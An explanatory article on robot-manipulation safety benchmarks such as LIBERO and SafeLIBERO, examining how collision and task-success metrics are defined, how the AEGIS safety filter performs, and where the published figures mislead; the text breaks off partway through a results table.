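# Safety benchmarks for robot manipulation: what collision and task-success metrics measure and where they mislead

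## Robot policies, simulated tasks and why success alone says little about safety

A safety benchmark for robot manipulation is a fixed set of tasks, nearly always simulated, on which researchers count how often a robot arm finishes the task and how often it hits, spills or breaks something. Most of these benchmarks date from 2025 and 2026. Older tests, which are still usually used to rank robot software, measure only the share of attempts in which the robot finishes the task. SafeLIBERO (2025) takes its tasks from LIBERO, one of the most widely used older tests, and adds obstacles. Understanding its results requires some knowledge of the software being tested, the simulator, and what LIBERO counts as a success.

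### From camera image to motion

A robot's policy is the program that turns its observations into motion commands. Most policies in this field are vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction ("put the bowl on the plate") and output robot actions. Two frequently tested examples are π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and OpenVLA-OFT.

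Hugging Face's *LIBERO*, a page in the manual of an open-source robot-learning library, describes a policy's inputs and outputs. The policy receives two images, one from a camera facing the table and one from the robot's wrist, plus eight numbers for the position, orientation and opening of the gripper. It returns seven numbers between −1 and 1. Six move and turn the robot's hand, or end-effector, and the seventh opens or closes the gripper. Each set of seven covers one control step, and there are twenty steps a second. A conventional controller then calculates the torque for each joint of the arm.

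The seven numbers control only the hand. The arm has seven joints, and the controller determines the elbow's position, so a policy can guide the gripper around a milk carton and still hit the carton with the forearm. The policy can also react late, because one call of the model can produce a batch of actions. In Hugging Face's runs of π0.5, the robot carries out ten actions before the model gets a new picture, so for half a second a toppling bottle has no effect on the commands. An ordinary VLA model also contains no explicit list of obstacles and no distance that it must keep from them. If it avoids things, that is because avoiding them was part of the behavior it learned to copy.

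An episode is one attempt at a task, from a fixed starting state until the robot succeeds or runs out of time. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SafeLIBERO, allows 300 control steps for short tasks and 550 for long ones, or 15 and 27.5 seconds of robot time.

### What the simulator keeps track of

LIBERO runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine. MuJoCo models a bottle as a body with a position, an orientation and a velocity. One or more geometric shapes ("geoms") attached to the body represent its surface. As the simulation advances, the engine finds pairs of touching geoms, lists each pair as a contact, and computes the resulting forces.

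The forces are deliberately approximate, because exact rules for rigid bodies with friction lead to equations that generally take a lot of computation to solve. MuJoCo's documentation describes a different formulation that reduces to a convex optimization problem, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. It allows "soft" contacts, in which two shapes may overlap slightly while the engine pushes them apart. One side effect is that shapes can touch without pushing on each other. *MuJoCo Integration*, a manual page for Newton, another physics engine that can use MuJoCo as its solver, describes a MuJoCo setting under which the engine detects a contact but applies no force until the overlap passes a threshold. So even with complete knowledge of the scene, a benchmark has to define what counts as the robot hitting something.

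The recorded force of a collision is even less reliable. MuJoCo resolves contact once per step, and *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) warns that this smooths out short, sharp impacts, so the reported magnitudes depend partly on the engine. The benchmark scores the safety of robot episodes from logs of this kind of data. A sample log gives the positions of the bowl and the plate at each step, followed by contacts such as a link of the arm pressing on the table with 12.4 newtons, about the weight of 1.3 kilograms.

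So the simulator has all the information needed to detect a knocked-over bottle, but the bottle affects the score only if the benchmark's tests use that information.

### LIBERO

LIBERO appeared in 2023 as a benchmark for lifelong learning, which it measures by how well a robot that learns one task after another carries knowledge from the old tasks to the new. It has 130 tasks for a simulated Franka arm. Researchers have since settled on four suites of ten tasks each, which they treat as a general test for ranking VLA models.

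In the Spatial suite, the robot always puts a black bowl on a plate, but the bowl's starting position varies (on the stove, in a drawer, next to a cookie box). In the Object suite, the robot puts a grocery item in a basket, and the item varies. The Goal suite varies the task, such as opening the middle drawer, turning on the stove or putting the wine bottle on the rack. Tasks in the Long suite combine steps, such as turning on a stove and then setting a moka pot on it.

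Each task defines starting positions and a goal in a small formal language. The worked example in LIBERO's *Task Generation* guide has a table with a cabinet, a plate and a bowl, and the bowl may start anywhere in a square five centimeters across. The instruction is "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". An attempt succeeds when both parts of the goal are true: Open (the top drawer) and In (the bowl, the top drawer). These conditions are geometric. RoboVerse, a simulation project that rebuilt LIBERO's checks and matched them against the originals on all 130 tasks, defines one object as On another when it is above the other, touching it and horizontally aligned with it. Anything the goal leaves out has no direct effect on the result.

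Policies now complete LIBERO tasks almost every time. Fan and colleagues ran 18 policies on the four suites, and 15 succeeded in more than 90% of their episodes, with the best at 97.9%. Hugging Face reports 97.5% for its own version of π0.5, against 96.85% for Physical Intelligence's. RLinf's *RL with LIBERO Benchmarks*, a guide to a toolkit for training by trial and error, reports that further training of this kind brings OpenVLA-OFT to about 98 or 99%. Hugging Face also cautions that a policy's success rate may shift by a few percent when it runs again with different random seeds. That shift is as large as the gaps between the best policies, so LIBERO success rates mostly no longer distinguish good policies from one another.

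Some of the high scores may also be partly due to the starting positions. Allada, Bhatia and colleagues audited the start states included with LIBERO and found that target objects in the Object suite vary in position far less than the declared five-by-five-centimeter regions imply. A policy that has largely memorized where to reach could therefore do well on that suite.

### Why the arm seldom hits anything

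Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO because objects in the original benchmark, LIBERO, "rarely collide with the robot arm during movement". The layout explains much of this. LIBERO's designers had no reason to put anything in the way, and in most of the tasks that Hu and colleagues reused, the hand comes down on an object from above, so it spends much of the trip over the clutter. The policies also learn from demonstrations in these same scenes, about 1,700 of them across the 40 tasks in Hugging Face's copy. A policy that imitates them well follows routes that already work, and those routes stay clear because the objects barely move from one episode to the next. A high score under these conditions is weak evidence that a policy would steer around something new.

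Fan and colleagues found that an object the robot was not supposed to handle moved by more than 5 millimeters in 9.7% of the LIBERO episodes where their check applied. The rate depends heavily on the scene. For π0.5 it was 1% in the Object suite and 23.5% in the Spatial suite, where the bowl often starts right beside another object. Not all of these movements are collisions in the everyday sense. The sample log for a Spatial task labels the plate a "bystander", so a bowl that lands on the plate and nudges it sideways would presumably count. Such a nudge is much milder than an arm hitting an obstacle hard, which is what SafeLIBERO's designers wanted to provoke.

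### A bowl, a plate and a bottle

The following episode is invented but follows LIBERO's rules. The robot's task is "put the bowl on the plate", from the Goal suite. A wine bottle, which other tasks in that suite involve, stands on the table between the bowl and the plate.

The policy receives two images and the instruction, and moves the hand over the bowl. By step 80 the gripper has closed on the rim. As the arm carries the bowl toward the plate, around step 110, its forearm hits the neck of the bottle. MuJoCo registers the contact and computes a force, and over the next second the bottle tips, falls and rolls toward the edge of the table. The policy continues because nothing in its training taught it to stop when a bottle falls. At step 150 it sets the bowl on the plate. The goal condition is now met because the bowl is above the plate, touching it and aligned with it, so LIBERO records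 a success and the episode ends after seven and a half seconds.

A policy that knocks over the bottle but still puts the bowl on the plate scores 1, the same as a policy that goes around the bottle. If the bottle rolls onto the plate and keeps the bowl off it, the policy scores 0, as it would if it had never found the bowl. The success rate therefore reflects a collision only when the collision makes the task fail, and it doesn't distinguish that failure from any other.

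In Fan and colleagues' runs, an older policy, OpenVLA-7B, succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts to pick up the bowl from beside the cookie box and put it on the plate, but it followed the benchmark's safety rules in only 7 of the 20. In that suite, the only rule the policy broke while succeeding was the one about moving other objects. Even the 15 policies with success rates above 90% broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of their episodes.

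Among policies tested on the same suite, Fan and colleagues found that a policy's rank on success was a poor guide to its rank on safety. On LIBERO, Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 completed 94.2% of its episodes and kept to the rules in 72.0%, while OpenVLA-7B completed only 69.4% but kept to the rules in 77.4%. Success does carry some information about safety, because failed episodes broke rules more often than successful ones did. Fan and colleagues suggest a plausible cause for the weak relation, though their data cannot prove it. Training rewards a policy for matching the demonstrated actions or reaching the goal, and neither the training nor the goal condition penalizes contact force or displacing a nearby object.

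### Safety filters

One remedy leaves the policy as it is and corrects its commands while the robot runs. A layer that does this is a safety filter, and the one that Hu and colleagues published alongside SafeLIBERO is called AEGIS. It rests on a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the boundary. In AEGIS, h is the distance between a simple shape around the robot's hand and a simple shape around the obstacle. At every step the filter takes the policy's command u_policy and looks for the command u that solves

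minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The first part keeps the new command as close as possible to the old one. The second limits how fast the hand may approach the obstacle. This limit gets stricter as the hand gets closer, and it never restricts motion away from the obstacle. Hu and colleagues set α(h) to 10h, so the hand may close in at up to 0.5 meters per second at a distance of 5 centimeters, 0.1 meters per second at 1 centimeter, and not at all at zero. In their model the hand moves at no more than 0.2 meters per second along any one axis, so the filter doesn't slow a straight approach along an axis until the gap is down to about 2 centimeters.

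The proof behind this covers the hand and the obstacle, provided that the two ellipsoids really do enclose them. AEGIS uses a separate vision-language model to pick out the single most critical object in the picture, then fits the obstacle's ellipsoid to depth measurements of that object. If the model picks the cream cheese instead of the wine bottle, the bottle is unprotected. The filter never protects the forearm because it models only the hand, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that other links of the arm sometimes collide. The ellipsoid around the hand also has a fixed size, so it does not grow when the gripper picks up a bowl. In the invented episode above, AEGIS could have worked as designed and the forearm could still have knocked over the bottle.

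The alternative is to train the policy itself to avoid collisions. This can in principle shape the motion of the whole arm, and it needs no obstacle model at run time. However, each policy requires new data and computing, and because training usually treats a collision as a penalty to weigh against other goals, it makes collisions rarer but does not rule them out.

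## How SafeLIBERO builds and scores its scenes

To tell whether a filter or extra training prevents collisions, researchers need to test it in scenes where an ordinary policy would hit something. Hu and colleagues published 32 such scenes as SafeLIBERO in December 2025, and IROS, a large robotics conference, accepted their paper for 2026. SafeLIBERO uses LIBERO's robot, tasks and goal conditions and adds an obstacle to each scene.

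### Tasks and levels

SafeLIBERO uses four tasks from each of LIBERO's four suites. In the Spatial tasks, a black bowl starts in one of four places, such as on the stove or on top of a ramekin. The groceries in the Object tasks are orange juice, chocolate pudding, milk and barbecue sauce. Most of the Goal tasks involve putting a bowl somewhere. Each Long task involves moving two things, such as a can of alphabet soup and a box of cream cheese. The obstacles are moka pots, storage boxes, milk cartons, wine bottles, mugs and books.

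Each of the 16 tasks has two versions, for 32 scenarios in total. In Level I, the obstacle stands close to the object the robot has to pick up or use. In Level II, it stands farther away but blocks the robot's path. The distinction between the levels "may be less obvious" for some tasks, according to *SafeLIBERO Benchmark Overview* on the project's website.

The per-task results show more collisions at Level I than at Level II, although the names suggest that Level II is harder. With the robot's hand limited to movement without rotation, π0.5 avoided collisions in 12.4% of Level I episodes and 25.0% of Level II episodes. OpenVLA-OFT and AEGIS also had more collisions at Level I. This is probably because the hand has to reach the target whatever route it takes, so it always comes near an obstacle beside the target but may by luck miss one along the way. In the milk task, π0.5 hit the obstacle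 in all 50 Level I episodes but in only 24 of 50 at Level II. For π0.5, the gap comes almost entirely from the Goal and Object suites, and the two levels were about equally hard in the Spatial and Long suites.

In one Goal task, the instruction changes between levels along with the obstacle's position. At Level I the robot has to open the top drawer and put the bowl inside, and at Level II it has to put the cream cheese in the bowl. (SafeLIBERO therefore has 17 different instructions, although its developers count 16 tasks.) AEGIS avoided collisions in 94% of the drawer episodes and 54% of the cream cheese episodes. Because the instructions differ, this 40-point gap doesn't measure the effect of moving the obstacle from the target to the path.

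### The starting states

The dataset card, *SafeLIBERO Benchmark*, describes how the software assembles a scene. The software first reads the task definition, which lists every object, and then loads a file with 50 lines. Each line is a complete starting state for one episode, with the robot's joint positions and velocities and 13 numbers for each movable object: three for its position, four for its orientation and six for how fast it is moving and turning. With 50 starting states for each of 32 scenarios, a full test takes 1,600 episodes.

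SafeLIBERO stores its starting states, so every research group can compare two policies episode by episode on the same 1,600 arrangements, and neither policy gets easier scenes by chance. But the obstacle and the other objects shift only "within a small range" in each scenario, so the benchmark is closer to 32 scenes with 50 slight variations each than to 1,600 different scenes. In the tests without rotation, π0.5 hit the obstacle in every episode of 7 scenarios, while in its best scenario it avoided the obstacle in 62% of episodes.

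A task definition can list several obstacles, but the collision test tracks only one. The developers' sample code picks the first object with "obstacle" in its name that it finds inside the workspace (above height zero and within half a meter of the center along both horizontal axes). It records a collision if that object moves. If the arm knocks over a can of soup that is part of the original scene, the collision avoidance rate doesn't change unless the can then pushes the obstacle.

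The files also don't specify what a safety method may know about the scene. AEGIS has to find the obstacle in camera images, while *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) presents a method that takes obstacle positions directly from the simulator. This is a reasonable choice because it tests steering separately from perception. However, comparing the resulting collision rates with those of a camera-based method is unfair to the camera-based method, and a table that lists both side by side can hide the difference in inputs.

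Other researchers have adapted the scenes, so "tested on SafeLIBERO" can mean different experiments. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains policies on Level I demonstrations and uses Level II to test whether they can avoid obstacles in new positions. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) ran all 1,600 original episodes and then made the obstacle move in some scenes, for example by sliding it 30 centimeters at 5 centimeters per second.

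### Three measurements

Hu and colleagues report three numbers for each policy. The collision avoidance rate (CAR) is the percentage of episodes without a collision. The task success rate (TSR) is the percentage of episodes in which the robot completes the task within the time limit, which is 300 control steps, or 550 in the Long suite. Execution time steps (ETS) is the average episode length, including episodes that run out of time.

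As in LIBERO, a collision neither ends the episode nor rules out a success, so researchers can see what happens afterward. Under this rule, π0.5 completed 57.8% of its episodes when free to rotate its hand, even though only 17.1% were free of collisions. A robot can also achieve a high CAR without completing the task. In the drawer task, without rotation, OpenVLA-OFT avoided the obstacle in 82% of its episodes but completed the task in 2%.

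For example, on the Level I task "put the bowl on the plate", again without rotation, π0.5 hit the obstacle in all 50 episodes, so its CAR was 0%. It still completed the task in 17 episodes, for a TSR of 34%, and its ETS was 257.1. With AEGIS, the same policy avoided the obstacle in 49 episodes and completed the task in 40, and its ETS fell to 164.5.

It is tempting to read the lower ETS as a sign that the robot worked faster, but much of the change follows automatically from the higher success rate. An episode can end only in success or at the time limit, so

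ETS = s × (average length of successful episodes) + (1 − s) × (time limit)

where s is the TSR as a fraction. Every failure adds 300 steps to the total in this scenario, or 550 in the Long suite, no matter what the robot was doing. The formula can also be turned around to find how long the successful episodes took. In the bowl-and-plate scenario, π0.5 needed 174 steps on average when it succeeded, and AEGIS needed 131. So AEGIS really was faster here, perhaps because the robot no longer had to push past the obstacle.

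Across whole suites the result reverses. AEGIS's successful episodes took longer than π0.5's in all four:

| Suite, without rotation | π0.5: ETS | AEGIS: ETS | π0.5: steps per success | AEGIS: steps per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 201.7 | 188.2 | 135 | 147 |
| Goal | 210.3 | 179.6 | 135 | 140 |
| Object | 223.0 | 201.3 | 157 | 177 |
| Long | 478.0 | 480.1 | 349 | 390 |

Part of AEGIS's extra time per success could be because it also succeeds in harder scenarios, which may take longer. But detours add steps even where AEGIS and π0.5 both succeed almost every time. With the bowl and the cabinet at Level II, π0.5 succeeded in 47 of 50 episodes and AEGIS in 48, but AEGIS took about 98 steps per success instead of 86, or roughly half a second more. AEGIS's low ETS mainly shows that fewer episodes ran out of time. It doesn't support Hu and colleagues' claim that the filter avoids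 unnecessary movement.

### Results with and without rotation

SafeLIBERO results come from two settings. In the translation-only setting, the robot's hand can move in any direction but can't turn, so it always approaches objects from above. In the full action space, the policy also controls rotation, as it normally would. Hu and colleagues justify the restricted setting by noting that most tasks involve reaching down to a table, so leaving out rotation focuses the test on where the hand goes. They applied the restriction to every policy.

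These are the averages over all 32 scenarios. AEGIS here means π0.5 with the filter added.

| Setting | Policy | CAR | TSR | ETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | OpenVLA-OFT | 15.1% | 22.8% | 323.2 |
| Translation only | π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% | 278.2 |
| Translation only | AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 262.3 |
| Full action space | OpenVLA-OFT | 11.3% (printed as 5.7%) | 26.2% | 313.9 |
| Full action space | π0.5 | 17.1% | 57.8% | 260.8 |
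| Full action space | AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% | 257.6 |

In both settings, AEGIS prevented most of the collisions and, on average, completed more tasks than π0.5 alone. The gain in task success varied between suites, and in the Long suite with full rotation AEGIS completed fewer tasks than π0.5. Collisions also remained common, with AEGIS hitting the obstacle in 498 of 1,600 episodes in the full action space.

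Removing rotation from the action space affects the policies unequally, even though the restriction applies to all of them. π0.5's success rate is 6.9 points lower than in the full action space, and 18.5 points lower in the Long suite. This is unsurprising, since the policy learned to control the hand's orientation and can no longer do so. AEGIS's average success rate hardly changes. The restricted setting therefore makes the filter's effect on success look larger, mostly by weakening the policy that the filter is compared with.

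The difference in collisions comes from AEGIS. Its CAR is 9 points lower with rotation than without it, while π0.5's changes by less than 2. Results from the full action space better indicate how the filter would perform with a policy as people actually use it, and they are less favorable to AEGIS on both measures.

Even the unfiltered policy's score depends on who measures it. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) reported a CAR of 23.1% for π0.5 on SafeLIBERO.

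### Percent and percentage points

In the first version of their paper, Hu and colleagues reported a 59.16% improvement in obstacle avoidance. In a later version, they reported an improvement of "over 50%". Both figures are differences in percentage points, and they come from different settings.

The first figure, 59.16%, is the translation-only difference in percentage points, 77.85% minus 18.69%. A relative increase of 59.16% would have raised the CAR from 18.69% to only 29.7%, whereas the actual CAR was more than four times the original. The later figure is the difference in the full action space, where 68.9% minus 17.1% is 51.8 points. The claimed gains in success are also differences in percentage points. The translation-only gain is 17.25 points, and the "nearly 10%" in the later version is 9.7 points in the full action space.

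The headline figure dropped from 59 to "over 50" because it now comes from the more realistic setting, not because AEGIS got worse between versions or someone failed to reproduce the first result. The project's website still leads with the translation-only numbers and notes the restriction further down, so writers who cite the two sources can give different figures for what looks like the same experiment.

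The same result can sound very different depending on how it is expressed. In the full action space, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9%, an increase of 51.8 points, or fourfold. Equivalently, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 82.9% to 31.1%, a decrease of 62%. That 62% is probably the most useful figure for someone who wants to know how much damage a filter would prevent, although a nudge and a smashed bottle each count as one collision. The ratio of CARs is the least stable measure because it depends heavily on the unfiltered policy's CAR. If π0.5 had avoided collisions in 23.1% of episodes instead of 17.1%, the same 68.9% for AEGIS would be a threefold increase.

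### An average that doesn't add up

Each suite has 400 episodes, so the overall average should equal the plain average of the four suite results. For OpenVLA-OFT in the full action space, the suite CARs are 8.3%, 19.5%, 11.5% and 6.0%. They average 11.3%, but Hu and colleagues report 5.7% in both their table and text. They may have divided the sum by eight instead of four, which gives 5.7%. The other 17 averages in the table match their suite results, apart from rounding.

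The error doesn't affect the main result, which compares AEGIS with π0.5, and OpenVLA-OFT has the lowest CAR either way. But it exaggerates the drop in OpenVLA-OFT's share of collision-free episodes when the policy is allowed to rotate its hand. The printed averages show a drop of almost two thirds, from 15.1% to 5.7%, but the correct average is 11.3%, a drop of only a quarter.

The per-task results also contain a much smaller inconsistency. Each scenario has 50 episodes, so each episode is worth 2 percentage points and every result should be an even percentage. But AEGIS's CAR in one Long scenario is 77%. Either this value is an error or that scenario had a different number of episodes. If the true figure is 76% or 78%, the average over all 32 scenarios changes by about 0.03 points. That is too little to affect the comparison with π0.5, but it makes the second decimal place in "59.16%" unreliable.

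## What counts as a collision

All the collision avoidance rates reported so far depend on a rule for deciding whether a collision has happened. Hu and colleagues call the episodes that count "strictly collision-free", but their paper doesn't state the rule. The sample code on the dataset card, *SafeLIBERO Benchmark*, contains the rule and doesn't use the simulator's list of contacts.

### The displacement test

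The code tracks only the first obstacle it finds in the workspace. At every control step it compares that object's position with its initial position:

d = |Δx| + |Δy| + |Δz|

If d is above 1 mm, the code records a collision and the time step, then stops checking. An obstacle that slides back into place therefore still counts as hit, and a nudge at step 20 followed by a crash at step 200 counts as one collision, at step 20.

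The sum of the three changes is usually larger than the distance the object has moved. Suppose the forearm brushes a milk carton and shifts it by 0.4 mm along each axis. The sum is 1.2 mm, so the code records a collision, although the carton has moved only √(0.4² + 0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.69 mm. A carton that slides 0.9 mm along a single axis has moved farther, but its sum is only 0.9 mm, so the code records no collision. The distance an object must move to register a collision therefore ranges from 0.58 to 1 mm, depending on the direction.

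This detail can get lost when other researchers restate the rule. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026), which evaluates a system on SafeLIBERO, describes the official test as movement of more than 1 mm at any point in the episode. Implementing that description as a straight-line distance makes the test slightly more lenient. This probably changes the results very little, because few collisions move an obstacle between 0.58 and 1 mm.

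The low threshold matters more. The formula uses the position of a single reference point on the object. If this point is 10 cm above the base of a wine bottle, a one-degree tilt moves it by about 1.7 mm, enough to exceed the threshold, so a bottle that wobbles and stays upright counts the same as one that falls over.

### Errors that follow from the code

Most of the test's errors can be worked out by reading the code. Only the last line of this table rests on measurements.

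| Event | Recorded as a collision? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The arm touches the obstacle but doesn't shift it past the threshold | No | Inferred from the code |
| The obstacle turns on the spot | No | Inferred from the code |
| The arm hits a different object, a fixture or the table | No, unless this moves the obstacle | Inferred from the code |
| Another object pushes the obstacle | Yes | Inferred from the code |
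| The obstacle is still settling | Yes | Inferred from the code |
| The obstacle moves, but the simulator lists no contact between it and the robot | Yes | Measured in two studies |

The code doesn't register a touch that leaves an object's position unchanged. Friction holds a storage box in place until the push on it is strong enough, and a gripper that presses down on a book from above may not shift it. A mug that spins around its reference point also keeps the same position, so the code doesn't register the spin. This second error is probably rare, because most real knocks move the object as well as turning it.

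The settling error depends on when the software stores the initial position, which the sample code doesn't show. SafeLIBERO's demonstration script, *main_demo.py*, keeps the robot idle for the first ten control steps, or half a second, so that the objects the simulator drops into the scene have time to land. If Hu and colleagues had stored the position before a drop of more than a millimeter, nearly every episode would count as a collision. AEGIS's 68.9% rules that out. A slower drift could still cause false alarms, because an obstacle that moves along one axis at 0.07 mm per second passes the threshold within a 15-second episode even if the robot never touches it.

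It would be easy to measure how often false alarms occur by running the scenes with a robot that does nothing, because any collision recorded would be a false alarm. The demonstration script already runs the scenes this way, but it stops after one second and has no collision test. It would need that test and a time limit of 300 or 550 steps.

### The contact test

An alternative is a contact test, which records a collision if MuJoCo's contact list pairs a shape on the robot with a shape on the obstacle. This test counts a touch even if nothing moves, and it does not count an obstacle drifting by itself as a collision.

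A contact test still needs rules for which contacts count, because a robot has to touch some things to do its job. If the robot is carrying a bowl, the rules must also specify whether the bowl counts as part of the robot. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark that checks robot episodes against formal safety rules, covers these decisions unusually thoroughly. It checks for contact between the robot's moving parts, or the object in its grip, and anything else in the scene. It allows the contacts that the task requires. The robot may touch the object it is supposed to handle and the handle or door it is supposed to operate. A grasped object may touch its destination and the surface it was picked up from. Every other contact is forbidden, regardless of force or depth. To prevent false alarms from the starting layout, the benchmark ignores any pair of shapes already touching in the first frame until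 they have separated for at least one frame.

The rule is simple and strict because it sets no minimum force. It forbids a zero-force contact just as it forbids a hard blow, whereas the displacement test would ignore the zero-force contact.

Other papers describe their collision rule in less detail. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter meant to keep the robot's hand from hitting any object except the one the policy is currently reaching for. Their collision rate on SafeLIBERO is the share of episodes in which the robot "contacted any non-target obstacle". They don't explain how they detected a contact, and the wording could describe either a contact test or a displacement test on several objects. On the original scenes, π0.5 without a filter had a collision in an average of 82.3% of episodes, almost the same as the 82.9% in Hu and colleagues' results.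 The similarity is consistent with the original displacement test but doesn't prove that they used it.

Contact can also be measured by time, but the results can be mistaken for collision rates. *SafeDojo* reports the average number of simulation steps with contact per episode. In *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies* (2026), which adds floating spheres to LIBERO's Object suite, "CR" is the percentage of control steps in which the robot touches an obstacle. If each of 100 episodes has 200 steps, 10 of them with contact, then 5% of steps have contact but 100% of episodes have a collision. A table that lists this "CR" beside Park and colleagues' "CR" would compare different quantities.

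### A recount by contact

Agarwal and Raghunathan applied both tests to the same episodes, using the displacement test for their main results and also logging contacts between the robot and the obstacle. They ran π0.5 alone and with each of three filters in scenes with moving obstacles. Their own filter guards the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper. OSCBF, a filter by other researchers, corrects the torques at the robot's joints. Each figure covers 3,744 episodes, split equally among six patterns of motion, including standing still.

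| System | Collisions by displacement | Collisions by contact | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without a filter | 65.62% | 53.85% | 11.77 |
| π0.5 with OSCBF | 48.96% | 31.86% | 17.10 |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 35.74% | 23.61% | 12.13 |
| π0.5 with Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter | 27.27% | 13.17% | 14.10 |

The four systems rank in the same order under both tests, but the filters look more effective when only contacts count. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter reduces collisions by 58% under the displacement test and by 76% under the contact test. It has 24% fewer collisions than AEGIS under the first test and 44% fewer under the second.

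The difference comes from episodes in which the obstacle moved but the simulator recorded no contact between it and the robot. These make up 18% of the episodes that the displacement test flags without a filter, and 52% with Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter. Agarwal and Raghunathan conclude that filtering removes contacts before it removes light disturbances, but movement without contact rose from 11.8% to 14.1% of all episodes. One likely reason is that some disturbances don't involve the arm's own surface, but in an unfiltered run the arm often hits the obstacle as well, so the episode is counted as a contact. When a filter prevents the hit, the same episode is counted as movement without contact.

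Such disturbances have several possible causes, and the published figures don't separate them. The arm may have pushed one object into another, or the obstacle may have bumped into something along its programmed route. Tracking error is another possible cause, because in these scenes Agarwal and Raghunathan measure displacement from the position the obstacle should have reached. At its usual speed of 5 centimeters per second, the obstacle travels 2.5 mm per control step, so a small tracking error could exceed the 1 mm limit. The robot may also have hit the obstacle with something it was carrying. Most people would call that a real collision, but a test that checks only for contact between the robot and the obstacle would presumably miss it. SafeManip's rule would catch it because it includes the object in the grip. The contact figures may therefore leave out some real collisions as well as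 the false alarms in the displacement figures.

The recount also doesn't establish how often the robot touches an obstacle without moving it. The contact rates in the table match the number of episodes with both a displacement flag and a contact. Either Agarwal and Raghunathan looked for contacts only in the flagged episodes, or every contact moved the obstacle enough to trigger the displacement test. In the first case, the recount could only lower the collision rates, and the true share of episodes with contact may be higher than the table shows.

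Research on robot navigation suggests that inferring collisions from a robot's movement can miss many of them. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, studied simulated robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. Their simulator registers a collision when a wall or furniture cuts a commanded movement short. Some navigation software instead infers a collision when a robot told to go forward moves less than 0.1 mm. In the usual setting, where robots slide along walls they hit, this movement test detected no collision in 77.7% to 87.6% of the episodes in which the simulator registered contact. For one navigation system, 41.7% of successful episodes included a collision according to the simulator's record, compared with 6.4% according to the movement test.

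The substitute measures how the robot moves, while SafeLIBERO measures how the obstacle moves, so these percentages don't carry over from one to the other. But both can miss contact. The substitute can miss it when a robot keeps moving as it slides along a wall, and SafeLIBERO can miss it when an obstacle stays still despite being pushed.

### Visible shapes and collision shapes

MuJoCo calculates contacts from collision shapes that are simpler than the shapes in the images and can extend beyond the visible surface. If a mug's collision shape fills the gap inside the handle, MuJoCo registers a contact when a finger passes through the gap without touching the visible mug.

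Wilkinson and colleagues tried to remove these false contacts. Their software checks every contact in the simulation and rejects those where the visible surfaces don't overlap. It also counts a collision when the obstacle moves without any recorded contact, which accounts for fewer than one in ten of the collisions they tracked. When π0.5 ran without a filter, 89% of collisions passed this check, compared with only 41% when it ran with their own filter, VLPSA.

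This gap is plausible. An unfiltered arm that drives into a carton overlaps with it by any definition. A filter lets the arm approach the obstacle but stops it just short, so much of the remaining contact happens in the thin layer between the collision shape and the visible surface.

The check changes the measured size of the filter's effect. Wilkinson and colleagues report collisions in 76.9% of episodes without a filter and 8.8% with VLPSA. If the 89% and 41% refer to episodes, the rates before the check would have been roughly 86% and 21%. VLPSA would then have reduced the collision rate by about 75% before the check and 89% after it.

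There is a good argument for the stricter definition, since a real mug has roughly the visible shape and nobody needs a robot to avoid the invisible padding around it. But contact with the padding produces forces in the simulator. These can shift the obstacle, so that the displacement test records a collision before the visible surfaces meet. They can also push the arm off its planned motion and into the visible surface. Wilkinson and colleagues give this as one reason why collisions still occur with their filter, so some of the collisions that remain after the check began as simulation artifacts.

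The check also favors their own filter, VLPSA, because it removed 59% of the filter's collisions but 11% of the unfiltered policy's. They therefore repeated the comparison with SafeLIBERO's original 1 mm rule. Every statistically clear lead in their results table remained, and no new ones appeared. The leading method changed on two measures, collision avoidance in the Goal suite and the overall share of episodes that succeeded without a collision. AEGIS was slightly ahead on both under the new definition, and VLPSA was ahead on both under the original rule, but neither difference was larger than the margin of error. The new definition therefore lowers VLPSA's measured collision rate but doesn't account for its lead over the other methods.

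### How far an object has to move

One millimeter is a strict limit for displacement, and other benchmarks allow more. Fan and colleagues set the limit at 5 mm for objects the robot wasn't supposed to handle, and describe this as a tight boundary between touching an object and pushing it.

Agarwal and Raghunathan tested the effect of the collision threshold on the original SafeLIBERO scenes, where the obstacle stands still. They replayed the robot's recorded actions, measured the obstacle's largest displacement in each episode, and recounted collisions with a threshold of 10 mm instead of 1 mm. At 1 mm, extending protection from the hand alone to the wrist and forearm as well reduced collisions from 31.31% to 25.19% of episodes, a gain of 6.12 points. At 10 mm the gain was 5.12 points, so about five sixths of the benefit remains when small nudges no longer count.

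The threshold makes even less difference for the unfiltered policy, π0.5. More than nine in ten of its collisions moved the obstacle by over 10 mm, so its collision rate of 83.44% would still be at least about 75% under the more lenient rule. π0.5 usually hits the obstacle in SafeLIBERO even when movements too small to see are excluded.

### Watching every object

A displacement test misses collisions with objects it doesn't track, whatever its threshold. Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *WBAG*, ran the 1,600 SafeLIBERO episodes with a test that tracks every object in the scene except those the robot may need to touch (the target, the goal and any supports that the task requires). An episode is unsafe if any tracked object moves more than 0.01 m from its settled position. The distance is again the sum of the changes along the three axes. The test tracks more objects than SafeLIBERO's but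 allows ten times as much movement. Measuring from the settled position also removes the false alarms from objects that are still dropping into place.

Zhen and colleagues' filter, also called WBAG, models the whole arm and, once the robot has grasped something, the grasped object. They compared it with AEGIS and several versions in between, all built on the same π0.5 policy.

| Filter | What it guards | Against which objects | Safe episodes | Safe and successful |
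|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None | 21.25% | 19.00% |
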